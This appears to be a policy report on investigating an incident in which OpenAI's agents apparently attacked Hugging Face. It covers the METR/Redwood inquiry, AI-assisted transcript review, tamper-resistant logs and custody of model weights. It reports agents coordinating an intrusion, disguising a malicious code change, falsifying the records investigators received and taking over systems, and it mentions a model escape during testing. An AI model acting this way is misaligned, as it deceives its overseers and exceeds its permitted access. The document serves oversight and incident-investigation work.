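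Staff at CAISI and AISI know how to test frontier models, but setting one up from a developer's files is a different job from querying it through an interface the developer maintains. Setup could plausibly take a few days if the machines are ready and the developer's engineers help. With neither, it could take months.

Running the model is also risky. Kahn reports that one of the most serious incidents involving Anthropic's models occurred while AISI was testing Mythos. A government laboratory that re-enacts a model's escape has to be better isolated than the system the model escaped from.

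### What a rerun can show

With the weights, investigators can test whether a behaviour can happen again. They can change the instructions, restore a safeguard or remove a tool, and see whether the model still does it. They can also check whether the model would do something worse under slightly different conditions, which nobody can learn from a transcript.

Investigators need to run the model many times, because its output varies from run to run. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of independent runs, they need about 3 ÷ *p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A behaviour that appears in one run in a hundred would take about 300 runs. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and roughly 1,200 used the main message board, so an investigator who ran the model a dozen times and saw nothing unusual would have learned very little.

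Rerunning the model cannot establish what actually happened. METR found that a large fraction of the agents, including every leading coordinator of the attack it had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, but it doesn't know why. The records of the system that started and stopped OpenAI's jobs could quite possibly explain this, but a rerun could not. Logs could quite possibly also show which files the agents copied and which passwords they saw, which a rerun cannot establish either. Victims need those answers first, so logs should have priority if an authority can get only logs or weights.

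### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is the best-documented example of outsiders reading a frontier developer's incident records. It included six days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure.

| Visit | Main records available | Share of the relevant activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board, late on the last day | Unknown |
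| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | About 30%, by a later estimate |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping | A bit over 90% |

OpenAI assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, but this search missed most of the activity. The last set came from a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the message board.

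The investigators could measure the gap because they had two kinds of record. They took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, they checked 15 messages about the attack and found the agent's transcript for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found transcripts for roughly 30%. With the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators could attribute 99 out of 100 messages, though some of those transcripts were incomplete. Any authority could use this test, provided it demands at least two records of the same events from different systems.

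On 3 August, METR asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying the full set would take substantial time to reconstruct. OpenAI then collected most of the data anyway, and the investigators had it 12 days after asking. A subpoena might not have shortened that wait by much, since OpenAI would still have had to search for the data.

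OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not examine the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems or whether the agents had attacked anyone besides Hugging Face for other reasons.

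### Critics of the inquiry and METR's answer

These limits drew a lot of criticism. Kahn asks why the investigators had only six days, why their scope was so narrow and why they could not use the main model. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about its restrictions on independent investigators in September, according to TechSpot.

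METR estimated that its datasets lacked a little under 10% of the activity on the message board, partly because some transcripts stopped early and others lost material when the agents' computing environments reset. Kahn also asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. The question is fair but goes beyond what METR found, because METR did not establish whether OpenAI still had the missing parts elsewhere. An investigator with legal powers could have required OpenAI to say whether it did.

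Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for the evidence themselves. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar called the company's reply of 31 August insufficient because it had not released the logs Casar had requested. OpenAI had instead pointed to its own publications and the METR inquiry. The investigators were not responsible for that, but it shows how a company can use a report with agreed limits as a reason to withhold records.

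METR responds that it disclosed the limits and took no payment apart from computing credits. It says that OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited it back to fix gaps METR had pointed out. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It improved on an earlier arrangement, in which METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model under a nondisclosure agreement that required METR to submit the text for OpenAI's approval.

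The inquiry produced important findings that OpenAI had not published, and did so faster than any government. But being open about the terms does not make up for what METR could not examine.

Developers may now be moving towards giving outside assessors more regular access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. Assessors who already have accounts and know the systems could start work on the day of an incident, if their agreements allow them to investigate it.

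### Reading a thousand transcripts

OpenAI removed the exact lengths of the transcripts from METR's report, but many ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. At that average, the 1,300 transcripts would total 6.5 billion tokens. As plain text, they would take up roughly 26 gigabytes, about 1% of the size of the trillion-parameter model, and could be sent in 21 seconds at 10 gigabits per second.

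The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for a different kind of behaviour. OpenAI raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Given the assumed lengths, 12 full readings would take about 33 hours at the lower limit and a little over three at the higher. An authority whose own servers processed a million tokens a minute would need 54 days for the same work.

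*OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that relying on AI for the analysis could weaken the investigation. Kahn quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, as writing that the AI analysis was "often missing key details, wrong", among other faults. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI check the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps overstated its seriousness.

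METR spot-checked as much as it could, but its AI agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to follow. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the model doing the reading, but says it could not rule it out. It also says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI, which is surely right.

Using another company's model would reduce the risk, but sending OpenAI's transcripts to Anthropic's servers, for example, might give a competitor OpenAI's trade secrets. Running an open-weight model on the authority's own machines avoids this. Hy4 Preview would fit on the same two servers as the trillion-parameter model, so an authority that buys those servers for testing weights could use them to analyse logs in the meantime. The authority should first try the model on transcripts that people have already read closely, to find out what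 it misses.

### Why one set of logs is not enough

Agents had falsified some of the records METR received, and the investigators discovered this only on their third visit. OpenAI had confirmed that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators had no reason to doubt that. A company can hand over exactly what is on its servers and still give investigators false records if the system under investigation could alter them first.

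The usual protection for digital evidence does not solve this. When officials copy a file, they compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum shows that the copy has not changed since then, but not that the file was accurate when they copied it. A checksum from 20 July, when OpenAI copied the message board, would not reveal any changes the agents had made on the 19th.

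Investigators therefore need copies from somewhere the agents could not reach. A developer can send its logs, as it creates them, to storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes, with separate passwords and preferably a separate team in charge. It could also send an outside body a checksum of the logs every hour. The checksum would not reveal what the logs contain, but investigators could later use it to check whether anyone had altered those logs since.

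Other companies' records are better still, because neither the agents nor the developer normally control them. Hugging Face, for instance, used a third party's logs as well as its own. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's technical account contained lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text and left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

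Outside records can also reveal activity that the developer has missed. When agents used the German wiki as a message board, public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. The Next Web points out that this was suggestive but not conclusive, because Azure has many other customers. Microsoft's records of which customer had which address could have shown whether the traffic was OpenAI's, so an authority should ask the cloud company for records as well as the developer.

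Comparing records requires accurate times. The July transcripts had none for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time. In tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An authority could easily ask for exact times at the start. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them all with the time and computing power available, although it retrieved 20 for checking.

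### Customers' data, trade secrets and a store worth robbing

Even transcripts of internal tests, like those from July, can contain personal data from the systems the agents broke into. An incident involving a customer's agent would raise much worse privacy problems, because the logs might include whole mailboxes or medical files.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK generally requires authorities to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It would be better for the company to preserve a complete original of the logs and give investigators a version with codes in place of names than to remove the names before handing the logs over. Removing names takes time and can remove evidence, since an email address in a transcript may be the only sign of who the victim was. With the coded version, investigators could ask for the name behind a particular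 code when they needed to warn someone.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because the harm usually comes from publication or a competitor's access. OpenAI let the investigators read complete transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and restricted what they could publish. It limited how they could quote that reasoning in public, but not in their private report to the company, which had more than 100 verbatim extracts. An authority could work the same way, but the authority, not the company, should make the final decision on what to publish. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies can accommodate inspectors because the makers of nuclear and aircraft systems do, and they also care about intellectual property.

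That argument is persuasive for access, but less so for taking the weights away. A government that collected weights from five developers would create a target more valuable than any one company's servers. Governments have lost dangerous software before. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. In May 2017, criminals or spies used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England.

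For most incidents, the authority can leave the weights where they are. It can order the company to preserve them, record a checksum so that nobody can substitute another version unnoticed, and test the model on isolated machines in the company's own building. If officials worry that the company will use or alter the model, the company can encrypt the preserved copy and give the authority part of the key, so that neither can open it alone. This would not stop a dishonest company from keeping another copy. The authority should probably take custody only if the company might destroy the weights or can no longer protect them, for example after a bankruptcy.
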